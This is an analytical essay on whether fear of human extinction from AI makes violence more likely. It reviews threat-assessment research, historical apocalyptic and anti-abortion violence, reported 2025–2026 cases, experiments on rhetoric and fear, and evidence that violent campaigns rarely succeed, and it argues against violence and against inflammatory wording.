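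Leakage can also come too late to prevent an attack. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, had posted hateful messages online but disclosed his intent only about a minute before he attacked, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*.

All of these studies looked back from known attackers and plotters, so they show how many attackers talked, but not how many people talk in the same way and do nothing. There are probably a great many such people. In *The Base Rate Study*, a survey of 2,108 members of the public, 22.6% knew of someone else's extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If most such threats were serious, attacks would be far more common.

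### What mental illness explains

*Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a meta-analysis, puts the lifetime rate of mental disorder among terrorists as a whole close to the rate in the general population. The rate was significantly higher for terrorists who acted alone than for all other terrorists combined, but still broadly in line with that of the general population.

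The difference is clearer for particular diagnoses. *Radicalisation in adolescents* cites a study in which 8% of lone actors had schizophrenia, 2% had delusional disorder and 2.5% were autistic, all higher rates than among group members or the general public. Fewer than 1% of people have schizophrenia, so that difference is large, but 92% of the lone actors did not have the diagnosis. Autism is a developmental condition, not an illness, and a rate of 2.5% among lone actors is a poor reason to suspect an autistic person of planning violence.

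The same review reports rates of mental health problems ranging from zero to 57% in different samples of radicalized adults, partly because researchers defined such problems differently. Across samples totaling 1,705 people, 14.4% had a confirmed diagnosis.

It is unclear why lone actors have higher rates of mental illness. Illness may contribute to some attacks, for example by making a person feel persecuted. Terrorist groups may also turn away recruits who seem unreliable, which would leave more people with severe illness among those who act alone, even if illness had no effect on their willingness to attack. A psychiatrist who knows a person's history may be able to tell whether illness played a part in that person's attack, but a diagnosis alone isn't enough to tell. A diagnosis is also almost useless for predicting violence, because almost no one who has it attacks anybody.

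### Why screening for beliefs fails

Governments and companies cannot effectively find dangerous people by searching among everyone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, because the base rate (the share of those people who become attackers) is too low.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose 1,000,000 people believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and 10 of them would attack someone over it. Suppose also that a test, perhaps a program that reads their posts, catches 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The test catches 9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. So it flags about 10,009 people in total, of whom 9 are attackers:

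9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

Investigators would have to look into about 1,100 people for each attacker they found, and they would still miss one attacker. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 non-attackers.

Screening by diagnosis would be much worse. If 1% of the believers had schizophrenia, investigators would again have 10,000 names. If 8% of attackers had it, as in the study of lone actors, the list would include, on average, fewer than one of the 10 attackers.

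The belief alone is the worst test, because it flags all one million people. Such screening can also do harm. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that badly chosen risk factors can stigmatize communities and so increase the risk of radicalization.

### Judging people by what they do

The same test is more useful if investigators start with behavior. Suppose acquaintances report 1,000 people for talking about attacking someone, and 10 of them would really do it. The test would flag 9 attackers and about 10 other people, so nearly half of those flagged would be dangerous. The improvement comes from the base rate, which has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. This is the main reason to prefer threat assessment, which judges individuals by their behavior. Threat assessment will still miss an attacker who tells nobody and does nothing visible.

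The TRAP-18 is a list of 18 indicators that professionals use to assess people who may commit terrorism alone. Some indicators describe a person's background, such as a personal grievance or failure at work. Others describe warning behaviors closer in time to an attack, such as "pathway" (researching, planning or preparing an attack) and "last resort" (a growing conviction that violence is the only option left and must happen soon).

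*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* summarizes two tests of the tool. Challacombe and Lucas applied it to 58 American "sovereign citizens", who reject the authority of the government. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 nonviolent crimes. Pathway behavior, leakage, last-resort thinking and identification with a violent role were more common in the violent group, with effect sizes from 0.33 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. The total score classified 75.9% of the 58 correctly. In the other test, Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but whom professionals had managed successfully. Half of the tool's 18 indicators differed between the groups, with similar effect sizes.

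An accuracy of 75.9% is useful but modest, since calling everyone in the sample violent would have been right 52% of the time. Both samples were small, and the outcomes were already known. Because the comparison groups were criminals and people already under suspicion, these results are no reason to run the TRAP-18 on a whole movement. Doing so would produce far more false alarms than the imaginary test above. Its proper use is to help decide how to respond to a person whose behavior has already worried someone, for example with an interview, treatment or a police investigation.

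### Kirchner and Moreno-Gama

Sam Kirchner's case fits some of this well. He moved up the action pyramid from PauseAI's lawful protests to illegal blockades and then, allegedly, to threats. But Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter blocked the same doors and stayed nonviolent, so the progression explains little by itself. His expulsion from Stop AI closely resembles unfreezing, but by the group's account he had already assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, so losing his friends may have made things worse but can't have started them. The 3N model fits awkwardly, because the people closest to him rejected violence and warned the police.

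A November 2025 commentary in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, was much more confident. It called Kirchner a "would-be assassin" and said he appeared to be a disaffected young man whom Stop AI had given a moral rationale. As evidence of the group's outlook, it cited his podcast remark that members did not care about their criminal records because "we're all going to be dead soon". That belief explains risking arrest for sitting in a doorway at least as well as it explains a threat to kill. The commentary acknowledged that it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man in the emergency call.

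If Daniel Moreno-Gama wrote the document police found, he felt a personal duty to set an example, which puts him at the top of the opinion pyramid. He also seems to have skipped the fourth floor of Moghaddam's staircase, because no group is known to have recruited him. The document's concern for humanity suggests McCauley and Moskalenko's caring-compelled type of lone actor, but the psychosis his lawyer describes suggests their other type, the disconnected-disordered. According to his lawyer, he had no criminal history. Having one is among the stronger correlates of radical behavior.

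His reported call for "Luigi'ing" technology executives might count as leakage, but it was ambiguous. The email he apparently sent to people at his former college was much more specific, but he sent it on the day of the attack, so it may have been as useless for prevention as Bowers's last post.

Two cases can't show how often fear of extinction leads to violence, or whether these men would have become violent over something else. Both cases are still allegations, and Kirchner may never have intended to carry out his alleged threat. The models can also fit almost any life story once the outcome is known. A better test would compare such men with people who share their beliefs and have had similar setbacks, as Bartlett, Birdwell and King did when they compared jihadists with peaceful radicals. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter would be good people to interview first.

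## Whether catastrophic beliefs and warnings make violence more likely

Expecting the end of the world rarely makes people violent. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said that humanity was living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief. Public warnings about AI could still push a few people towards violence, especially warnings that call individuals murderers or give readers nothing they can do about the danger, but nobody has tested this directly.

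### Movements that expected the end of the world

In the early 1840s, tens of thousands of Americans believed William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher who had calculated from the Bible that Christ was about to return and cleanse the earth with fire. His followers settled on October 22, 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. They were certain of the date and could blame a sinful society, but they did not attack anyone. Mobs attacked them and broke up their meetings. After the day passed, some of Miller's followers founded what became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, whose members have often served in wars as unarmed medics.

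The Millerites expected God to destroy the world. They believed their own task was to repent and warn others, so violence would have achieved nothing.

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, compared groups that were caught up in violence. Some believed they had to fight to bring about the new world. Others, such as the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, were attacked by outsiders who thought them dangerous. A few turned violent because internal problems and outside opposition together threatened the goal they cared about most. On her account, a group's leadership and its relations with outsiders matter as well as its prophecy. Her cases are mostly famous disasters, though, and nobody has a full list of the groups that expected the end of the world and then disbanded peacefully.

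### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known violent case. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga class in 1984. He predicted a catastrophic war, and at first he taught that Aum could prevent it or save many people from it if enough people trained spiritually. As the group met setbacks, he described the war as larger and harder to avoid. He also taught that killing someone could benefit the victim by saving them from bad karma.

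Aum's violence started inside the group. In 1988 a follower died during harsh religious training, and the leaders hid the death. The next year they killed a member who knew about it and wanted to leave. They then murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The leaders meant the subway attack to disrupt police raids they knew were coming.

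Ian Reader, who studies Japanese religion, stresses these internal pressures in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000). In *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton puts more weight on Asahara's wish to bring on the war he had predicted. Both explanations can be true, since the doctrine made murder seem acceptable and the secrets gave the leaders a reason to kill particular people. But most of Aum's roughly 10,000 members in Japan knew nothing of the killings, although they had heard the same prophecy.

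People worried about AI have no leader like Asahara whom they must obey, and their best-known figures argue with each other in public. A small fringe commune could still develop some of Aum's features. According to Lifton, Asahara wanted the catastrophe to come, whereas someone who fears extinction from AI wants to prevent it and believes that particular people are causing it.

### Attacks on abortion providers

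Opponents of abortion are a closer comparison in this respect. Many believe that each abortion kills a child. Taken literally, this means that identifiable doctors are carrying out a mass killing and that the law protects them. In Gallup's polls, between an eighth and a quarter of American adults, or tens of millions of people, have usually wanted abortion to be illegal in all circumstances.

Anti-abortion attackers have killed 11 people in the United States, all between 1993 and 2015. Courts convicted six men of these killings and found a seventh unfit to stand trial. If 30 million people shared the killers' belief about abortion, that would be about one killer for every four million believers. Bombings and arsons were more common. The National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers, has counted more than 200 since 1977.

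Paul Hill, a former minister, publicly argued that killing abortion doctors was justified as defense of others. He circulated a statement saying so and found only about 30 people willing to sign it. In July 1994 he shot dead a doctor, John Britton, and Britton's volunteer escort, James Barrett, in Pensacola, Florida. Hill's actions can't be explained without his belief that abortion kills children, even though nearly everyone who shared that belief stayed peaceful. Fear of AI could likewise be essential to explaining an attack even if nearly everyone who has that fear stays peaceful.

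The killings began soon after two political defeats for opponents of abortion. The Supreme Court upheld the core of the constitutional right to abortion in 1992, and a president who supported that right took office in January 1993. The timing fits the idea that some people turn to violence once they lose hope in lawful means, but a single case is weak evidence for it.

In the 1990s, anti-abortion activists also made "wanted" posters of individual doctors, including Britton and David Gunn, the first doctor killed. Nobody has shown that a poster caused a murder. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that later posters naming other doctors were illegal threats, even though they did not explicitly threaten anyone, because readers knew that doctors on earlier posters had been killed. The court objected to attaching the claim that abortion is murder to a named person in a setting where such people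 had been shot, not to the general claim, which millions of people make lawfully.

### The Zizians

Some writers say fear of AI has already produced a group of killers. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, calls the Zizians a "murder cult" of AI doomers. Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's leader. LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

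Officials link the group to six deaths. Two of the dead were members. A landlord shot one during an alleged attack on the landlord, and a border agent shot the other.

| Event | Who died | Main charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham: attempted murder of Lind, and murder over Borhanian's death | Trial postponed several times (February 2026) |
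| Shooting at a house in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 31, 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko: murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder: murder | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Shooting at a traffic stop in Vermont, January 20, 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut: murder, assault and gun charges | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty (July 2026) |

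None of the reported charges against LaSota is for a killing. Maryland police arrested her in February 2025 with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, and all three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. Blank was released on bail a year later, according to the Star Tribune (2026). LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge granted her lawyers' request for a competency evaluation in that case. She will defend herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, November 2026).

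Fear of AI was among the group's ideas. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe, but then fell out with the rationalists, a community interested in reasoning, philosophy and the dangers of AI. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against a rationalist organization. Members reportedly also held radical views on veganism, animal rights and gender identity. MCAC's *Courtroom tensions flare as ‘Zizian’ cult murder case nears trial* describes them as people who "claim AI is a danger to humanity".

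Abrams goes further and says that LaSota embraced violence to stop AI. The alleged killings do not support that claim. Lind was a landlord, and VTDigger reports that prosecutors identified Dao as one of his tenants. Lind was due to testify against Dao and Leatham when he was killed, according to Courthouse News (2025). Michelle Zajko's parents had been estranged from her for about a year when they were killed. Maland died after his colleagues stopped a car on a highway. Officers had been following its occupants for days, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). None of the victims worked on AI, and their deaths could not have delayed the development of superintelligence.

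If the allegations are true, the Zizians look more like a small version of Aum than like the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. They were isolated, and their conflicts with the law got worse after each incident. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes three of them living in box trucks at the end of a dirt road. Believing that everyone's survival was at stake may have made ordinary rules seem unimportant to them. A trial might produce evidence of that, but for now the case is of little use for judging how warnings affect the public.

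### The charge that warnings radicalize people

Weiss-Blatt argues that talk of imminent doom creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous, and her stronger evidence concerns Stop AI. In a press release for the day he disappeared, Sam Kirchner said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved and everyone else. He had earlier said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, said of OpenAI that "these people want to see you dead". In 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if AI developers got the treatment their recklessness deserved, many "would have a bullet put through their head".

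Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for seeing the danger early. In December 2024, almost a year before the lockdown at OpenAI, she asked publicly whether the movement was creating the next Unabomber.

However, her examples come from one group, which reportedly had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers. Reichstadter wrote the most violent sentence she quotes, and he is not known to have attacked or threatened anyone in person. She also doesn't separate forecasts, such as "AI could kill everyone", from accusations against people who can be identified and found, such as "OpenAI is attempting to murder everyone". Her evidence is mostly about accusations, but her conclusion covers forecasts as well.

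Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues more generally that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and may come to think ordinary ethical rules no longer apply. Her examples include Islamic State and white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She adds that Daniel Moreno-Gama told podcast reporters before the attack that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Her examples are all violent, so they can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence, and the poll she cites suggests that this is rare.

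Abrams's later GNET article, *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), quotes a finding that fear of technology has a "robust association" with support for political violence among American adults. This is the most relevant statistic in the dispute, but it doesn't settle the question, because fear of technology includes fear of lost jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. The association also doesn't show whether fear makes people support violence or some other trait, such as distrust of institutions, causes both.

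### The reply that true warnings must be spoken

The AI researcher David Krueger called AI companies' security teams when Kirchner disappeared. He thinks it is a double standard to hold people who warn about AI responsible for a stranger's actions. He points out that environmentalism is a larger and older movement, and its extremists have mostly damaged property. He suspects that movements turn violent mainly in response to violent repression, though he admits that abortion clinic bombings don't fit this pattern.

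In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that critics often demand silence without asking whether the warning is true. After the firebombing, one critic wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such attacks and had to stop. If they all stopped, the public would lose its chance to act on a danger that some of the people building AI also describe.

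Mowshowitz agrees that truth is a good defense of a forecast but doesn't excuse every way of expressing it. He argues that people should stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, or calling violence the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them, even if they believe such words are accurate. He accepts numerical estimates of the chance of extinction, and conditional statements such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", from people who believe them. He thinks these are claims about cause and effect, while "anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer" assigns moral blame.

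PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home. Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public chat server, none of them an explicit call to violence, but had no formal role in the group. Nobody knows whether anything he read there changed him or whether he joined because he was already frightened. PauseAI said that a thriving pause movement is how society avoids such extreme situations, and described itself as the peaceful path. This wording was unfortunate because it can be read as "support us, or expect more of this." Mowshowitz thought the statement risked inflaming things further. Lawful activism could plausibly help by giving frightened people something to do, but studies of activism and violence disagree with one another.

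Some of the most dangerous talk comes from people who are not worried about extinction. Mowshowitz collected posts telling AI safety advocates that they would be bombing data centers or attacking executives if they really believed what they said. A frightened reader who takes such a post seriously concludes that sincere people use violence, which the advocates deny. The next section covers whether that inference is valid, but people who make it as a taunt should consider that frightened readers may see it.

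### AI executives gave the same warnings

After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that AI executives had used such rhetoric themselves for a decade. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

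In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else and that people should challenge it. The industry did spread the story, but academics outside it have given similar warnings, and the story could be true even if it is useful to companies.

PauseAI's campaigners warn that AI could kill everyone and call on governments to stop it. An executive who gives the same warning, but says that AI is coming anyway and that his own company will build it, leaves the listener with much less to do. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the concern that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, also objects that mainstream debate treats AI upheaval as something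 to which "we can only adapt".

Platformer similarly argues that people who think they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws should be less likely to turn to violence, so it matters that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. This means that a fair rule about rhetoric would apply to executives as well as their critics, though it does not make Altman responsible for an attack on his home.

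### Experiments on violent language

In experiments published in *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe gave Americans campaign messages that differed only in whether they used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fight", or neutral words. He then asked about their support for violence against political leaders and the government. The metaphors had little effect on most people, but they increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities. This effect was clearest among young adults.

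An average can therefore hide a reaction in the few people most likely to become violent. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalyzed observational studies and experiments from 1995 to 2025, also singles out young adults. It sorts individual predictors into political identities, psychological characteristics and attitudes towards one's political system. The last category makes it more plausible that despair about democracy affects support for violence.

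Better evidence about behavior comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared anti-refugee posts on a far-right party's Facebook page with attacks on refugees. When such posts were more common, attacks rose most in towns with many Facebook users. The link weakened sharply during local internet outages and Facebook disruptions. This pattern strongly suggests that the posts, or the discussion around them, contributed to attacks.

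The posts in the German study expressed hostility towards a group of people, which an extinction warning need not do. The study is therefore better evidence that calling AI researchers murderers could lead to violence than that publishing an estimate of the probability of extinction could. Wayne (2023) argues in *Terrified or Enraged?* that anger may play a larger part than fear in public reactions to terrorism where terrorism is rare. If the same is true of AI, accusations are more worrying than forecasts, because accusations make people angry.

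### Experiments on fear

Health researchers have spent decades testing frightening messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined studies with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The messages worked better when they told people what to do and assured them that they could do it. The review found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

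A 2000 review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that messages changed behavior most when they combined strong fear with convincing advice on how to respond. Strong fear without such advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or deciding that the message was manipulative. Witte's explanation is that people try to control a danger if they think they can deal with it, and otherwise try to control their fear.

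In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. The disastrous ending increased skepticism about global warming among students who strongly believed that the world is just. The study was small, and it measured skepticism rather than violence.

None of this research shows that hopeless warnings cause violence. The studies suggest that people who hear a warning about AI with no remedy will most likely stop listening. But campaigners who want people to act still have reason to offer a workable response, so the same advice applies to persuading people and preventing violence. The comparison with smoking is imperfect because a smoker can remove most of the danger by quitting, while no individual can stop superintelligence. So a warning about AI has to persuade readers that acting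 together can work.

### What nobody has measured for AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people read a warning about extinction from AI and then answered questions about violence. There is also no good estimate of what share of people who expect extinction from AI think violence against developers is justified, or of how that share compares with the rest of the public.

General surveys provide some evidence. The Centers for Violence Prevention at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022, and their *Political Violence* lists a paper reporting that support for it fell in mid-2026. Alarm about AI up to that point therefore did not coincide with a general rise in support for violence, though a small dangerous minority could still have grown while the average fell. The surveys also came before Jacob Coxon's widely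 read warning in September.

A useful experiment would randomly assign several thousand adults to read different versions of the same warning. One version would give only the forecast. Another would also describe lawful actions and evidence that they can work, a third would call executives murderers, and a fourth would say that nothing can stop AI. A control group would read about something else. The researchers would compare support for violence in each group, looking separately at young adults and people who score high on aggression. They would have to give everyone accurate information afterwards.

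Researchers could measure whether a warning's wording changes opinions, but they will probably never know exactly how many attacks the warning caused or prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning reaches 100 million people and makes one in 20 million violent. That would be five new attackers, a serious problem, but a survey of 10,000 people would be very unlikely to include any of them.

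### How to word a warning

Until better evidence exists, it is sensible for speakers to keep the information in their warnings and drop wording that only adds danger. They lose little by wording warnings carefully, so it is worth doing even if the effect on violence turns out to be small.

A speaker should say how likely they think extinction is, over what period, and whether the estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain if superintelligence is built should say so, and should add that people can still choose not to build it. "We are all going to be dead soon" leaves that out. To a desperate reader, it also implies that there is no time for lawful methods, although nobody can know that.

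Warnings should name lawful actions and explain how they could help. People can write to a legislator about a ban on superintelligence, vote, join a legal protest or, if they work in AI, refuse to work on dangerous projects. Vague appeals to "do something" or "do whatever it takes" are poor substitutes. A petition that the speaker privately considers useless is also a poor substitute, because people need to believe that the response can work.

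Speakers should also avoid describing individuals as murderers. The word is usually inaccurate, because murder normally requires intent, and executives who expect AI to benefit people do not intend to kill them. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is a severe accusation, but it describes recklessness, since a gambler may do terrible harm while hoping to win. The essayist Rebecca Solnit quoted him under a much worse title, *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), which implies intent.

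None of this should protect companies from criticism. A campaigner can name an executive, quote his promises, show that he broke them and demand that he resign. "OpenAI is trying to murder your children" could become "I think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, OpenAI is trying to build it, and Congress should forbid it". The second version is at least as alarming, and it includes a policy that readers can ask for. Executives should follow the same advice and stop describing the technology they are choosing to build as inevitable.

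## The argument from extinction risk to violence, premise by premise

Critics of AI safety advocates often say that anyone who really believed AI could kill everyone would have to approve of violence to stop it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a newsletter article about the attack on Sam Altman's home, makes this charge at length. It accepts that advocates seem sincere when they condemn the attack, but claims that their ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". The argument it attributes to them has four premises:

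1. AI is likely to cause human extinction.
2. Violence against the people or companies building it would lower that risk.
3. No lawful means would lower it.
4. Stakes this high override the ordinary ban on violence.

Violence is justified only if all four premises are true. Dossier focuses on the claim about stakes, arguing that a consistent utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, must accept more extreme responses to larger harms. It never explains how an attack would make extinction less likely.

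Critics usually consider the conclusion monstrous and infer that the fear of extinction must be false or insincere. A frightened person could instead accept both the premises and the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, answered both in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he published after the attack. He points out that the critics' inference is a fallacy, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous even if someone could use the danger to excuse a crime.

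### Why fear alone does not justify violence

Someone can be certain that AI will kill everyone and still have no reason to attack anyone, because an attack might not reduce the danger. Yudkowsky compares this to a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

A commenter on the essay objected that whoever threw the firebomb would not recognize himself in this example, because Altman does influence the development of AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back. This comparison is better because it shows the attacker's likely mistake, which is to assume that removing a person with a real connection to a danger would remove the danger.

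The same mistake is behind the taunt that advocates would bomb data centers if they believed what they said. People have a reason to act on a belief only if they also think the act would help and is permissible. In 1945 many people feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. As Yudkowsky notes, they did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it. They built a coalition for international controls, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on many of them despite their hostility to each other.

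### Whether stopping one person or company would help

A superintelligence could kill people anywhere in the world, no matter where it was built. Yudkowsky concludes that a ban has to work everywhere, because data centers would still cause the disaster if they were legal only in Iceland. An attack can remove at most a few people or buildings, and he argues that others would quickly replace them.

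He gives examples at each level of the industry. If Demis Hassabis decided that AI was too dangerous and tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the main supplier, already has more demand than it can meet. If the researcher who was about to make the next discovery died, another would make it a few months later.

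OpenAI's history supports him. In November 2023 its board lawfully fired Altman. Within days, Microsoft had offered to hire him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. The board gave way, and Altman returned after five days. He evidently mattered a great deal to his staff, but even if he had stayed away, the work would have continued at OpenAI or Microsoft.

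In many causes, partial success helps. Blocking one coal-fired power plant, for example, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But Yudkowsky argues that with superintelligence, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people and would only make everyone die slightly later. The delay would be shorter than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and the rest would continue.

His case is weakest on delay. A few extra months could be valuable if alignment researchers or governments used them well, and some people may be harder to replace than he thinks. But an attack also affects what governments, companies and the public do with the extra time. If it discredits the people asking for a treaty, it could lose more time than it gains. So whether violence would lower the risk depends mostly on its political effects, which researchers have studied for other causes.

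### Whether violent campaigns succeed

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. They reported that 51% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2015 succeeded, compared with 27% of violent ones (Chenoweth and Stephan 2016). In April 2026 they posted an erratum and corrected tables for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, so anyone quoting exact figures from older copies should check them.

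Nonviolent campaigns have since become less effective. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) blames both cleverer governments and weaknesses in the movements themselves. The success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even more. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that just under 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth attributes the gap to movement size, because large movements tend to win and more people will join a movement if they don't expect to kill or die for it.

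The advantage of nonviolence may not extend to every group. The World (2021) describes a reanalysis in which nonviolent movements were about 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones when they drew on a country's dominant ethnic group, but had no advantage when they drew on ethnic minorities. The comparison may also understate how effective violence is, since some groups may take up arms because they are already losing.

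These campaigns were all quite different from an attack on an AI company. They involved large organizations that wanted to replace a government, whereas people who want to ban superintelligence need governments to act for them. A lone attacker has no mass movement and no plausible way to win by force. The most relevant finding is probably that the number of supporters matters, because a ban needs wide public support and frightening people is a poor way to get it.

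#### Effects on public opinion

Psychologists have tested how protest tactics affect people outside a movement, typically by having them read about a protest and asking whether they support it. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies with 4,598 participants. Nonviolent tactics increased support by 0.25 standard deviations (*d* = 0.25) compared with violent ones. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about a nonviolent protest would express more support than a randomly chosen person who read about a violent one about 57% of the time.

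The estimate for violence was *d* = −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), which is too close to zero to show that violence either helps or harms a cause. So the experiments suggest that violence wastes an opportunity to win people over. The individual results also varied widely, and what people say after reading an article may not match how they vote.

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s related to real votes. According to PoliSciData's summary of his results, nonviolent protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, was associated with a gain of 1.6% to 2.5% in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. Violent protests probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, and may have decided that year's election. Wasow attributes the difference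 to newspapers, which covered peaceful protesters as people demanding rights but riots as a problem of law and order.

Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests from coincidence. Rain keeps people at home, and it falls regardless of a county's politics, so comparing wet and dry places is close to an experiment. Dickens (2025), in *Do protests work?*, rates this evidence as medium quality, but rates Wasow's evidence on nonviolent protests as low quality because it didn't come from a natural experiment.

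Other evidence points the other way. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that voters in Los Angeles became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 riot. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, argue that repeated riots can exhaust a government's resources and its will to resist. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Enos warning against easy comparisons between the 1960s and today, because racial attitudes have changed and the 1960s riots were far more destructive.

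These studies concern crowds with a visible grievance, not one man who throws a firebomb at a house at night. A lone attacker cannot exhaust the resources of the United States. He can get a lot of press coverage, but the coverage of the attack on Altman's home was largely about the attacker and the movement he had read about.

#### The radical flank effect

A movement's extremists can help or harm its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. They might help by making the moderates look reasonable, so that officials prefer to deal with them, or do harm by making the whole movement look dangerous.

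There is evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones in the same movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organizations received more money from white donors as Black militancy grew in the 1960s. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical in comparison.

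Studies of whole campaigns give the argument for violence less support. Chenoweth and Stephan conclude that violent flanks are typically a disadvantage for nonviolent mass movements. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* adds that campaigns that win with a violent flank tend to win despite it. The two kinds of evidence can be reconciled, since an experiment can find increased approval of a moderate group without showing that the group gets what it wants.

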